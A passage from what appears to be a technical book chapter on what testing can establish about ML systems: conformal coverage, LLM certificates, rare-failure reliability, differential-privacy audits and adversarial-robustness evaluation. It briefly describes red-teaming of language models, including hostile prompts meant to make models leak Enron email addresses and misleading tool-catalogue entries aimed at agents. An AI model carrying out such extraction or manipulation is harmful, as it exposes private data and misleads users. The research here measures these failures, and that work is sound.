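The proof is by counting. With the score of the new picture's correct label, there are 1,000 scores. If the new picture comes from the same source as the others, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the correct label. The proof holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model will produce large, useless sets, so a suite should report the size of the sets along with the coverage.

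The promise is about an average, so a tester can check it. The tester can take 1,000 fresh labelled pictures and count how many of their sets contain the right label. Chance affects both the fresh pictures and the original 999, so any result from about 87 to 93 percent is consistent with the promise. A stricter test of the code is to pool all the labelled pictures, split them at random many times and average the coverage, which should be almost exactly 90 percent. This tests only the code, because random splitting makes the two halves alike. Checking that the promise holds in use requires fresh data from the place of use.

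Coverage can also be very uneven. If one picture in nine is difficult, sets that contain the right label for 95 percent of ordinary pictures and 50 percent of difficult ones still average 90 percent coverage.

When the data change, the ranks are no longer equally likely, so the proof fails. Suppose the model performs worse on images from a clinic's new scanner, and the correct label now scores above the old threshold a quarter of the time. Coverage then falls to 75 percent. The program still returns sets, and nobody can measure the drop without labelling some of the new scans. Once the clinic has enough labels, it can compute a new threshold, which restores the guarantee until the data change again.

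### Certificates for language models

The hard part of making an average-case claim about a language model is stating where the inputs come from. A fixed list of questions is a small sample of what people might ask, and the model may have seen it in training. In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) wrote programs that generate questions at random, so the source of the questions is explicit and anyone can draw new ones.

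Their programs start from a knowledge graph, a large network of facts in which each link joins two things, such as a drug and a disease it treats. Each program picks a short chain of links and turns it into a question, such as which drug treats one disease but is dangerous for people with another. It adds several answer options and passages that contain the answer. In the harder setting, it shuffles the passages and mixes in text about something similar but irrelevant. Fifty sources used facts from Wikipedia, each starting from a different topic, and another nine used medical facts. For each source, the researchers drew 250 prompts and computed a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of correct answers. A certificate took 10 to 20 minutes.

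The table gives the average lower and upper bounds, in percent. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

| Model | Wikipedia, plain | Wikipedia, distracting text | Medicine, plain | Medicine, distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89 | 64–75 | 97–100 | 92–98 |
| GPT-4o | 80–89 | 62–74 | 97–100 | 85–95 |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 54–66 | 33–45 | 93–98 | 75–85 |
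| Llama (1B) | 30–41 | 22–33 | 43–56 | 39–52 |

The evidence that distracting text does harm is convincing, since it lowered GPT-4o's score on the Wikipedia questions by roughly 17 percentage points. The paper's claim that ordinary benchmarks inflate performance is less convincing. Its fixed list of Wikipedia questions, which had no distracting text, was mostly easier, and GPT-4o's score of 88 percent on that list lies inside its interval for plain questions.

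Each of the 50 Wikipedia certificates has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so two or three of them may be. An average over topics can also hide one where the model does badly. The averaged ranges are far too wide for the overall average, because the 12,500 prompts (50 certificates with 250 each) estimate that average to within about one percentage point.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) shows how much the choice of source for test cases matters. It tests whether a language model picks a suitable tool, such as a program for looking up flights, when strangers have added misleading entries to the catalogue. After 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the success rate was about 20 percent in the two hardest tests. The generator used in the paper writes each new batch of misleading entries in response to the model's last choice. Yeon and colleagues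 expect that a generator that ignored those choices would give a figure close to the one for a clean catalogue. Both figures would be valid certificates for their own sources, and a buyer would have to decide which source resembled the real catalogue.

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) have since built a programming language for specifying such sources. They used a program that generates driving scenes to certify that the vision model Qwen-VL gives wrong or unsafe advice at least 90 percent of the time for right turns in the rain. Few runs are needed to certify that a model fails this often, but a great many are needed to certify that its failures are rare.

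### Failures too rare to sample

Civil aviation has long required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this for one program would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Two papers from 1993 analyze the consequences of such requirements.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough, because the common ones are found first and each later one takes longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a military command system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure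 and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the software. In their model, after $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

So 1,000 hours without failure give an even chance of another 1,000 without failure, and a 95 percent chance of only about 53 more. An observer who starts with more confidence can end with more, but most of it then comes from the starting belief, which needs its own evidence. A good development process provides some of that evidence, but seldom enough. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

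Another hope was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. In experiments, separately written versions failed together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Both papers reject the calculation that two versions that each fail once in 10,000 inputs would fail together only once in 100 million, which assumes that their failures are independent. The same objection applies when one language model checks another's answers.

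Later work has mostly accepted these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but recognizes that it is hard to demonstrate very high reliability that way. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the UK Ministry of Defence, concludes that the methods do not suit all software but are valuable where they do.

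Large numbers of test runs are now more practical. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but take little time to test. They calculated that a system that gets one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need about 16 months of testing. They thought few life-critical systems were like this, but many machine learning models are, since they answer separate requests and a tester can run many copies at once. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) drew a million samples for each of 50 prompts, which took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. At that pace, three billion runs would take about two weeks on 480 processors, which a large company could afford.

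The assumptions then limit what testing can establish. If the test inputs leave out a situation that makes up one in a million inputs in use, failures in that situation alone could raise the failure rate to a thousand times a one-in-a-billion limit. Nobody knows the inputs of a public chatbot precisely enough to rule this out.

For a single fixed prompt this problem disappears, because the only randomness is in how the model samples its words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling* in this case. The method alters the model so that harmful answers become common, samples from the altered version, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples it can estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would have only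 a 5 percent chance of including a harmful answer. But Nazeri and colleagues point out that such estimates carry no guarantee. If the altered model hardly ever produces one kind of harm, the estimate will probably miss it.

Nazeri and colleagues instead search for harmful answers and add up the exact probabilities the model assigns to them. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the true harm rate, even if the search is poor, so it can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

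*BEAVER* (2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer. The program keeps a tree of partial answers and always extends the most likely unfinished one. The total probability of the answers found acceptable so far is the lower bound, and one minus the total for those found unacceptable is the upper bound. In one experiment, the researchers used 300 hostile prompts to try to make five models reveal email addresses from the leaked Enron archive. By combining the tree search with a Clopper-Pearson interval over the prompts, they certified with 95 percent confidence that, for every model, at least 42 percent of such prompts have more than a 10 percent chance of producing an address.

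The method needs access to the model's word probabilities, and the tests capped answers at 16 or 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Even with answers this short, when the researchers tested Gemma-3-12B for toxic language, the lower and upper bounds on the share of acceptable output averaged 3 and 32 percent. These bounds show that the model does badly on these prompts, but a method that leaves 29 percent of the output unexamined cannot certify a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

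## Can an experiment refute a mathematical guarantee?

A proven guarantee can still be worth testing, because the proof covers the algorithm on paper and the code people run may not match it. Differential privacy is a clear example, since its guarantee is a numerical limit that a tester can try to exceed.

### What differential privacy promises

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its cancer patients and publishes the model. Anyone who can work out that Anna's record was in the training data has learned that Anna has cancer. Guessing whether a particular record was in the training data is called *membership inference*.

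Differential privacy limits how well any such attack can work. It requires training to involve chance, so that the same data can lead to many different models. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that are identical except that $D'$ also contains Anna's record. A training algorithm $M$ is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P[M(D')\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D)\in S]+\delta$$

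The same must hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, and for every other person's record and every other data set. A small ε (epsilon) means one record hardly changes the chance of any outcome. At ε = 0.21, adding a record can make an outcome at most 1.23 times as likely. At ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times. δ (delta), often about 1 in 100,000, is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit. With δ = 0, the guarantee is called *pure* differential privacy.

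The standard private training method, DP-SGD, works in many small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the change to the model's weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. The program shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length (*clipping*), sums the gradients and adds random noise. Clipping limits the *sensitivity*, the most that one record can change the sum, and the noise has to be large enough to hide a change of that size. A proof converts the amount of noise and the number of steps into a value of ε. If the code gets the sensitivity wrong, it adds the wrong amount of noise, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

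### From the definition to a test

An attacker looks at a finished model and answers "member" or "not a member". The models that lead to the answer "member" form a set $S$, so the definition applies to them. The chance of landing in $S$ when the record was in the data is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), and the chance when it was not is the false positive rate (FPR). Therefore

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}\le e^{\varepsilon} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

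For example, if an attack has a true positive rate of 30 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent, then ε is at least ln 3, or about 1.1, and any claim of a smaller ε is false.

A *privacy audit* estimates the two rates by training many models with the record and many without it. To allow for sampling error, the auditor puts the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for the true positive rate and the upper limit for the false positive rate into the formula. The result is a lower bound on ε, whereas the proof gives an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the proof or the code has an error.

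### The backpropagation clipping case

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a variant of DP-SGD called backpropagation clipping, whose developers had published their code. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the code produced models with 98.9 percent accuracy and a claimed guarantee of ε = 0.21 with δ = 0.00001. The method appeared to beat the state of the art by a factor of 30.

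The audit had three steps:

1. Take an extra image of a digit, give it a wrong label and draw a checkerboard pattern in one corner, so that a model that has trained on it is likely to remember it.
2. Train 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus this image.
3. Compute each model's loss on the image, a number that is low when the model expects the label. Answer "member" if the loss is below 2.64.

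| Training data | "Member" answers per 100,000 models | Confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
| With the image | 4,922 (true positives) | at least 4,491 |
| Without the image | 174 (false positives) | at most 274 |

The limits give

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{0.04491-0.00001}{0.00274}=\ln 16.4>2.79$$

This is more than ten times the claimed value, and the chance of getting it by luck is below one in ten billion. If the claim were true, the true positive rate could be at most 339 per 100,000 when the false positive rate is 274 per 100,000. The attack missed 95 percent of the models trained on the image, but an audit can still succeed because only the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate matters.

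Tramèr and colleagues had first trained 26,000 models to compare 25 candidate images, and 2,000 more to choose the threshold of 2.64. They then discarded all of these models and started again, to avoid the bias from picking the best of several candidates.

They estimated that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject ε = 0.21 with 99 percent confidence, which would take about eight hours on one graphics processor. That count excludes the 28,000 models used to choose the image and the threshold, so an auditor starting from scratch would probably need more than 1,000 models.

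The cause was a mistake about averaging. The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's influence by 4,096. It then clipped the result to a fixed length, so one image could still change the total by that full length. But the code divided the sensitivity by 4,096 again, so it added only 1/4,096 of the noise it needed. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

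The theorem says that training is private if the noise matches the sensitivity. The experiment refuted the claim that this program met that condition, not the theorem itself. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which made the models considerably less accurate. Much of the method's apparent advantage had come from using too little noise.

Anyone who could see the gradients could also have caught the bug without training thousands of models. If one example can change a sum by at most $s$, then a batch of 4,096 examples can't produce a sum longer than $4{,}096\,s$, but the original code broke this limit.

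### Why a failed attack confirms nothing

The guarantee is a worst-case claim about every record, every data set and every attack, so an audit can refute it but not confirm it. If the checkerboard image had not revealed a violation, another image might have. The 2.79 is a lower bound, and with so little noise the true ε was probably much higher.

The number of models also limits what an audit can find. Suppose an auditor tries a perfect attack on 1,000 models trained with the record and 1,000 trained without it. The upper confidence limit on the false positive rate is still about 3.7 in 1,000, so the formula cannot give a lower bound on ε above about 5.6. Such an audit would pass any program claimed to satisfy ε = 8, including one that added no noise. Refuting that claim would take about 11,000 models of each kind, even with a perfect attack. A certificate that mentions a passed privacy audit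 should therefore also give the largest lower bound the audit could have produced.

Better statistics can reduce the computation an audit needs. The formula above allows for any kind of randomness, but DP-SGD uses Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and an auditor who assumes this can work out how often rare outcomes should happen from how often common ones do. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with Gaussian noise that satisfies ε = 1. At a false positive rate of 23 percent, no attack can have a true positive rate above about 31 percent. Even for an attack that reaches this limit, the general formula gives a lower bound on ε of only 0.3, while an analysis built for Gaussian noise gives a bound of 1 from the same two rates.

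In their tests with an attacker who sees every training step, the Gaussian analysis came close to the true ε with 1,000 observations, while the general formula needed 100 million. They also planted three bugs in code with a claimed ε of 1.27 per step and compared the Gaussian analysis with three older analyses.

| Planted bug | Gaussian analysis | Three older analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping after averaging instead of before | Detected, with ε above 35 | All detected it, with ε below 10 |
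| Only 100 different noise patterns | Detected | One detected it, two missed it |
| Too little noise | Detected at a true ε of 1.57 | All missed it, even at a true ε of 2.17 |

The older analyses could detect a glaring bug, but not noise that was somewhat too weak. The Gaussian analysis may estimate ε incorrectly if the noise is not Gaussian. It can still refute the maker's usual claim that the code adds Gaussian noise of the stated size.

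The auditor's level of access matters at least as much. Nasr and colleagues trained image classifiers with a proven privacy limit of ε = 8. For one type of network, their best lower bound on ε was about 7.1, from two training runs, when they could insert their own gradient at each step and inspect every update. The bound was only about 1.6, from 2,000 training runs, when they could only add an image at the start and examine the finished model. For a data set of random pixels, they could not measure any privacy loss from the finished models.

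It is unclear how much of that drop comes from weak attacks. The proof assumes an attacker who sees every step, and someone with only the finished model may really learn less. But an audit of finished models could easily miss a bug that raised the true ε well above the claimed value.

### Auditing with one training run

Training a model a thousand times for an audit is impractical when each run costs millions of dollars. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one run because it tests many records at once. The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 test records, known as *canaries*, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training the model, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and may skip the doubtful ones.

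Before training, the odds that a given canary is in the data are even. Under pure differential privacy, the finished model can shift those odds by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so each guess is right with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

When ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, an auditor guessing which canaries were in the training data can expect to be right at most 75 percent of the time. If the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right, the 95 percent lower limit on the success rate is about 84 percent, so ε is at least about 1.6. The hard part was proving that this calculation is valid even though all the canaries go into the same model, which Steinke and colleagues did, with a small correction for δ.

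They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 5,000 canaries and full access to the training steps. The models' accuracy at ε = 8 was 76 percent, compared with 78 percent without the audit.

| Proven upper limit on ε | Lower bound from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

This is impressive for a single run, but the audit's lower bound is still far below the true ε. If a maker claimed ε = 2 and a bug had doubled it to 4, the audit would probably give a lower bound of about 1.8, and the program would pass.

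More canaries will not always close the gap. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, described three simple programs that give no privacy in the worst case, yet leave a one-run auditor guessing hardly better than a coin:

- *Name and Shame* publishes one record, chosen at random. The auditor learns how one coin fell and nothing about the rest, and a single correct guess is no evidence because half of all guesses are correct anyway.
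- *All or Nothing* usually publishes nothing, but occasionally publishes the whole data set. A single run will probably miss the disaster.
- *XOR* publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of zeros and ones is odd or even. Someone who knows every entry but one can work out the last, but an auditor who has to guess them all learns nothing useful.

An audit that trains the model many times, changing one record, would eventually expose all three, although a rare disaster could take a very long time to appear. For DP-SGD, Keinan and colleagues consider the problem in the XOR example the most serious. Each canary affects the model a little, and the canaries' effects blur together. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) adds that a one-run audit is possible only if the program draws on many independent sources of noise. A program that publishes a single noisy total draws only one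 random number, so one run gives one observation, however many canaries the auditor uses.

Researchers are still improving the method. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) designs canaries that are easy to detect but interfere less with each other. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses the fact that canary scores roughly follow a bell curve, and *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) gets a stronger signal without training any extra models. These changes can bring the lower bound closer to the true ε, but they can't turn it into an upper bound.

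Some published audits also overstate their confidence. Nasr and colleagues chose the best decision threshold on the same data they used to compute the bound, and Steinke and colleagues reported the best of several settings. Both groups acknowledge that this is not strictly valid, and fresh data would fix it. Stopping an audit as soon as the result looks convincing causes a similar error. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) offers a procedure that allows early stopping without this error.

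### What black-box testing cannot do

Some limits would remain even with a better attack or more computing power. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) proved that no finite number of runs is enough to verify pure differential privacy with *black-box* access, where the tester chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs.

A very rare output can break the guarantee. Suppose a program always prints "done" when Anna's record is not in the data, but prints her name about once in a trillion runs when it is. No value of ε covers this, because the chance of printing her name is zero without her record and positive with it. Yet even with her record in the data, a tester who runs the program a billion times has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing only "done". For any number of runs, some program leaks too rarely to be caught.

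Allowing a positive δ makes verification possible in principle, since this program would satisfy the guarantee with a δ of one in a trillion. But checking δ to a precision close to δ itself takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ runs. For the δ of 0.00001 in the backpropagation clipping case, that is ten billion training runs, or roughly 9,500 years on one graphics processor at two models a minute. Those runs would cover only one pair of data sets, and the number needed also grows with the number of possible outputs, which is enormous for a neural network.

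Gilbert and McMillan also proved that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. If a tester can catch every violation using a certain number of outputs, then whenever there is a violation, an attacker can use the same number to tell some pair of neighbouring data sets apart. Violations of a strong guarantee are by definition hard to exploit, so they are also hard to find.

This is consistent with the successful audit of backpropagation clipping, because testers can catch some violations even though no black-box procedure is guaranteed to catch them all. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar limit: ε cannot be estimated without assumptions about how the outputs are distributed. A simple method works if the probabilities change smoothly from one output to the next, but the tester has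 to trust the maker about the smoothness. If the estimate contradicts the claimed ε, the maker was wrong about ε or the smoothness. However, a program that breaks the smoothness assumption could leak more than claimed and still produce an estimate that agrees with the claim.

### Looking inside the code

Most known privacy bugs are ordinary programming mistakes, which are easier to find in the code than in its outputs. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of 12 open-source privacy libraries and reported 13 violations.

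Their tool runs a program twice. In the first run, it records the output of every function that adds noise. It then removes or changes one record and runs the program again with the same random numbers, but makes each noise function return its recorded output. Everything outside those functions should be identical in both runs, and any difference means private data has leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on it. The tool also compares the inputs to each noise function in the two runs. If they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the noise is too weak.

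In one example, a program counts records, doubles the count and adds noise. The code declares a sensitivity of 1, but adding a record changes the doubled count by 2. A single pair of runs exposes the mistake without an attack or any statistics. A second tool separately samples each noise function that the tester does not trust, which takes far less computation than rerunning the whole program. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) had already warned that black-box tests can take millions of runs, and that testing two stages together is less likely to reveal a bug in the first than testing the first alone.

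| Library | Bug | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Trims extreme values, then uses the untrimmed data | One outlier can swamp the noise |
| Diffprivlib | Computes sensitivity from a feature's lower limit and ignores the upper one | The declared sensitivity can be zero |
| Synthcity | Some settings reduce the noise to zero | The program releases the true value |
| MOSTLY AI | Runs two private computations but counts only one | The true ε can be twice the reported one |
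| Opacus | Uses the exact number of records during training | A small leak that matters mainly for small data sets |
| SmartNoise SQL | Omits a logarithm from an accounting formula | Reports more privacy loss than necessary |

The total is given as 13 faults, but the paper's summary table marks only 12. The fault in SmartNoise SQL makes the reported guarantee too cautious and leaks nothing. There may also be more faults, because Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug they found in each implementation. Four of the 12 libraries in the table had no reported faults.

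Whether the Opacus bug counts as a violation depends on the definition of neighbouring data sets. The number of records is private if neighbours differ by an added record, but if a record is replaced instead, both data sets have the same number of records and using it reveals nothing. Two claims of ε = 1 can therefore refer to different guarantees, so a certificate should include the definition as well as the value of ε.

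Even when it inspects the code, the test can reveal a privacy violation but cannot prove that there are none. The tool checks only the data sets and code paths that the tester tries, so it will miss bugs on other paths. The tester also has to mark the noise functions by hand and control the random numbers, which is difficult when a program runs on many machines. Formal verification can prove that code is private, but usually only if the developers rewrite it in a specialized language, which few have done.

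Still, a suite can find more with the same amount of work if it has access to the code. Tramèr and colleagues needed thousands of training runs to estimate the effect of weak noise from finished models, while a tester who can see the gradients can compare their size with the declared sensitivity in a single step. Gilbert and McMillan, who had proprietary software in mind, concluded that either the verifier must accept a weak guarantee or the owner must give up some information. A company that otherwise keeps its code secret can still let an outside laboratory run gradient checks on the company's premises. The laboratory would also have to confirm that the code it examined was used to train the released model, which it could do with the kind of hardware-signed record that Duddu and colleagues built.

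## When can a robustness result be believed?

People use the word "robust" for several different properties of an image classifier. A classifier may cope with natural corruption, such as fog, blur or a badly compressed file. It may be stable, giving the same answer when a scene changes slightly between video frames. Or it may withstand an adversary who searches for whatever small change will fool it. A tester can check claims about corruption and stability by sampling, because they concern average behavior, but sampling cannot confirm a claim about adversaries, because it concerns the worst case.

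### Three tests on ImageNet

Morik and colleagues tested all three properties for their care labels, using four classifiers that were published between 2012 and 2019 and come already trained with PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. The top-ranked label is right for 56.5 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures with AlexNet, 69.0 percent with VGG11, 69.8 percent with ResNet-18 and 74.0 percent with MobileNetV3-Large.

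The corruption test uses ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies effects such as noise, blur and fog to ImageNet's test pictures at five levels of severity. Let $E^f_{i,c}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $i$, and $E^f_{\text{clean}}$ its error rate on unaltered pictures. With $k$ types of corruption and a baseline classifier $b$, the *relative mean corruption error* is

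$$\text{rel. mCE}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\frac{\sum_i\left(E^f_{i,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_i\left(E^b_{i,c}-E^b_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The score compares how much corruption raises the classifier's error rate with how much it raises the baseline's. The formula in the care label paper also divides by the number of severity levels, which must be a slip, because the baseline would then score 0.2 instead of 1. AlexNet scored 1.00, which suggests it was the baseline. ResNet-18 scored 1.02 and MobileNetV3 scored 0.94.

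These scores are easy to misread. Suppose fog raises AlexNet's error rate by 35 percentage points, from 43 to 78 percent. A score of 1.02 for ResNet-18 then means that fog raises its error rate by about 36 points, from 30 to 66 percent. ResNet-18 has a worse score than AlexNet but mislabels fewer foggy pictures. Someone choosing a classifier for use in fog needs to know its error rate in fog, which the score doesn't include.

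The stability test uses ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark of short sequences in which a picture changes a little from frame to frame. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the *flip rate* is the share of frames whose label differs from that of the frame before:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{F_1+F_2+\dots+F_m}{m(n-1)}$$

Here $F_i$ is the number of times the label changes in sequence $i$, which has $n-1$ places where it could change. AlexNet's flip rate was 0.11, ResNet-18's 0.08 and MobileNetV3's 0.07. In a sequence of 30 frames, AlexNet would change its label about three times and the other two about twice. The flip rate does not measure whether the labels are right. A program that labels every picture "cat" has a perfect flip rate of zero, and correcting a mistake halfway through a sequence raises a classifier's flip rate.

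### A closer look at the noise test

The care label lists the adversarial test under "noise", although the changes are anything but random. The test uses *projected gradient descent* (PGD), an attack that relies on knowing the network's weights. It calculates, for each value in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's loss, and shifts every value in the harmful direction. It then repeats the process from the altered picture:

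$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\epsilon}\left(x^t+\epsilon\cdot\text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the correct label $y$, and sgn keeps only the direction of the slope. The projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. (This ε is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.) Each step has size ε, so a value can only end up at the original, ε above it or ε below it. The usual version of the attack takes smaller steps and searches more finely.

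Morik and colleagues then looked for the largest ε that does not harm accuracy. They started at 0.001, ran ten steps of the attack and measured accuracy. If accuracy fell too far, they halved ε and tried again. All four results are therefore 0.001 halved some number of times. The last column compares each result with 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record, assuming that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

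| Classifier | Halvings | Largest harmless ε, in millionths | An 8-bit step is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 6 | 15.62 | 250 |
| MobileNetV3 | 11 | 0.49 | 8,000 |
| AlexNet | 12 | 0.24 | 16,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 13 | 0.12 | 32,000 |

MobileNetV3, AlexNet and ResNet-18 are one halving apart, the smallest difference the search can detect. A result of 0.49 millionths means the true limit is between 0.49 and 0.98 millionths, and a result of 0.24 means it is between 0.24 and 0.49. So two neighbours in the table may be practically equal in robustness, or one may be almost four times as robust as the other.

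The results are tiny because the test allows so little loss of accuracy. Morik and colleagues give a threshold of 0.0001, apparently for the largest acceptable drop. That allows five labels to change across ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, and none across the subset of 3,000 that they used to measure running time. They do not say which set the noise test used, but either way the result depends on a handful of pictures that the classifier was already close to labelling differently. The other pictures could be very robust or very fragile without affecting it.

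This also makes the result depend on the size of the test set. With twice as many pictures, the smallest change that alters any picture's label will typically be about half as large, which halves the classifier's result. If a single picture determines the result, two equally robust classifiers would also differ by at least a factor of two, by chance alone, in roughly two tests out of three.

For the results at the bottom of the table, rounding may also have determined some of the labels. PyTorch normally uses 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.06 millionths apart between 0.5 and 1. ResNet-18's result is only twice that spacing, and rounding inside the network can produce errors of a similar size.

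A grade built on these figures, such as the poor one that ResNet-18 received, therefore means very little to a buyer. An attacker who uploads an ordinary image file has to change at least one value by 1/255, and the search never tried an ε that large. The paper concludes that the networks are highly vulnerable and unfit for safety-critical uses. That is probably right, since attackers can easily fool networks trained without a defence, but this test is poor evidence for it because even a very robust classifier could have six fragile pictures among 50,000.

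A more useful test fixes ε at a size an attacker could realistically use and measures the model's accuracy under attack. Most research on adversarial robustness does this, often with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

### Why weak attacks make weak models look strong

Accuracy under attack is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. A better attack might succeed where this one failed, so the figure is only an upper limit on the classifier's true robustness. A developer who tests a new defence with a poor attack will report a high figure, perhaps in good faith.

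A program might round every pixel to the nearest of 16 brightness levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. PGD follows the slope, so it leaves the picture unchanged, and the program seems perfectly robust. An attacker who tries larger random changes, or who calculates the slope for the network behind the rounding step, may easily cause a misclassification.

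Many published defences have relied on gradients that mislead the attacker. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found this in seven of nine defences from a single conference. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though the developers had tried to design attacks suited to their own defences.

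Breaking defences by hand takes skill and time, and each new defence needs its own attack. In 2020, Croce and Hein therefore released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that a developer cannot flatten just by scaling up the network's outputs. The third searches for the smallest harmful change. The fourth changes random squares of the picture and does not use slopes, so the rounding trick would not stop it. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 published models, and for all but one, accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

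RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models give up, took 98 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 from the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the leaderboard's top model as a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that it kept about 74 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Even the top model therefore fails on about a quarter of the test pictures under this attack.

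The 74 percent figure may be close to the truth, since some evidence suggests that AutoAttack finds most adversarial examples for models like these. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA, an attack built on a different principle, which matched AutoAttack's results on CIFAR-10. If AutoAttack were missing many adversarial examples, BETA would probably have found some of them. But both attacks may miss the same ones, and developers who know that everyone will test with AutoAttack's four attacks can end up with a defence that stops only those four.

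Less thorough testing also raises the score. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ran only three attacks on a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those on the leaderboard. This is harmless when a paper reports the shortcut and applies it to every model, but it could change the ranking of two models with similar scores.

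A robustness result also applies only to the saved version of the model that was tested. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports an experiment in which a network's accuracy under attack jumped about 100 passes into training, then fell significantly as training continued. A certified model that is trained a little longer may therefore lose some of its robustness, even if its results on the training images keep improving.

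### Proving that no small change works

A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to a particular picture alters its label, which an attack cannot prove. A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true claim, given enough time.

Most verifiers work out the range of values that each unit in the network can take. Suppose a network has a single input $x$ between −1 and 1, and its margin, the lead of the correct label over its rival, is

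$$1.5-\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

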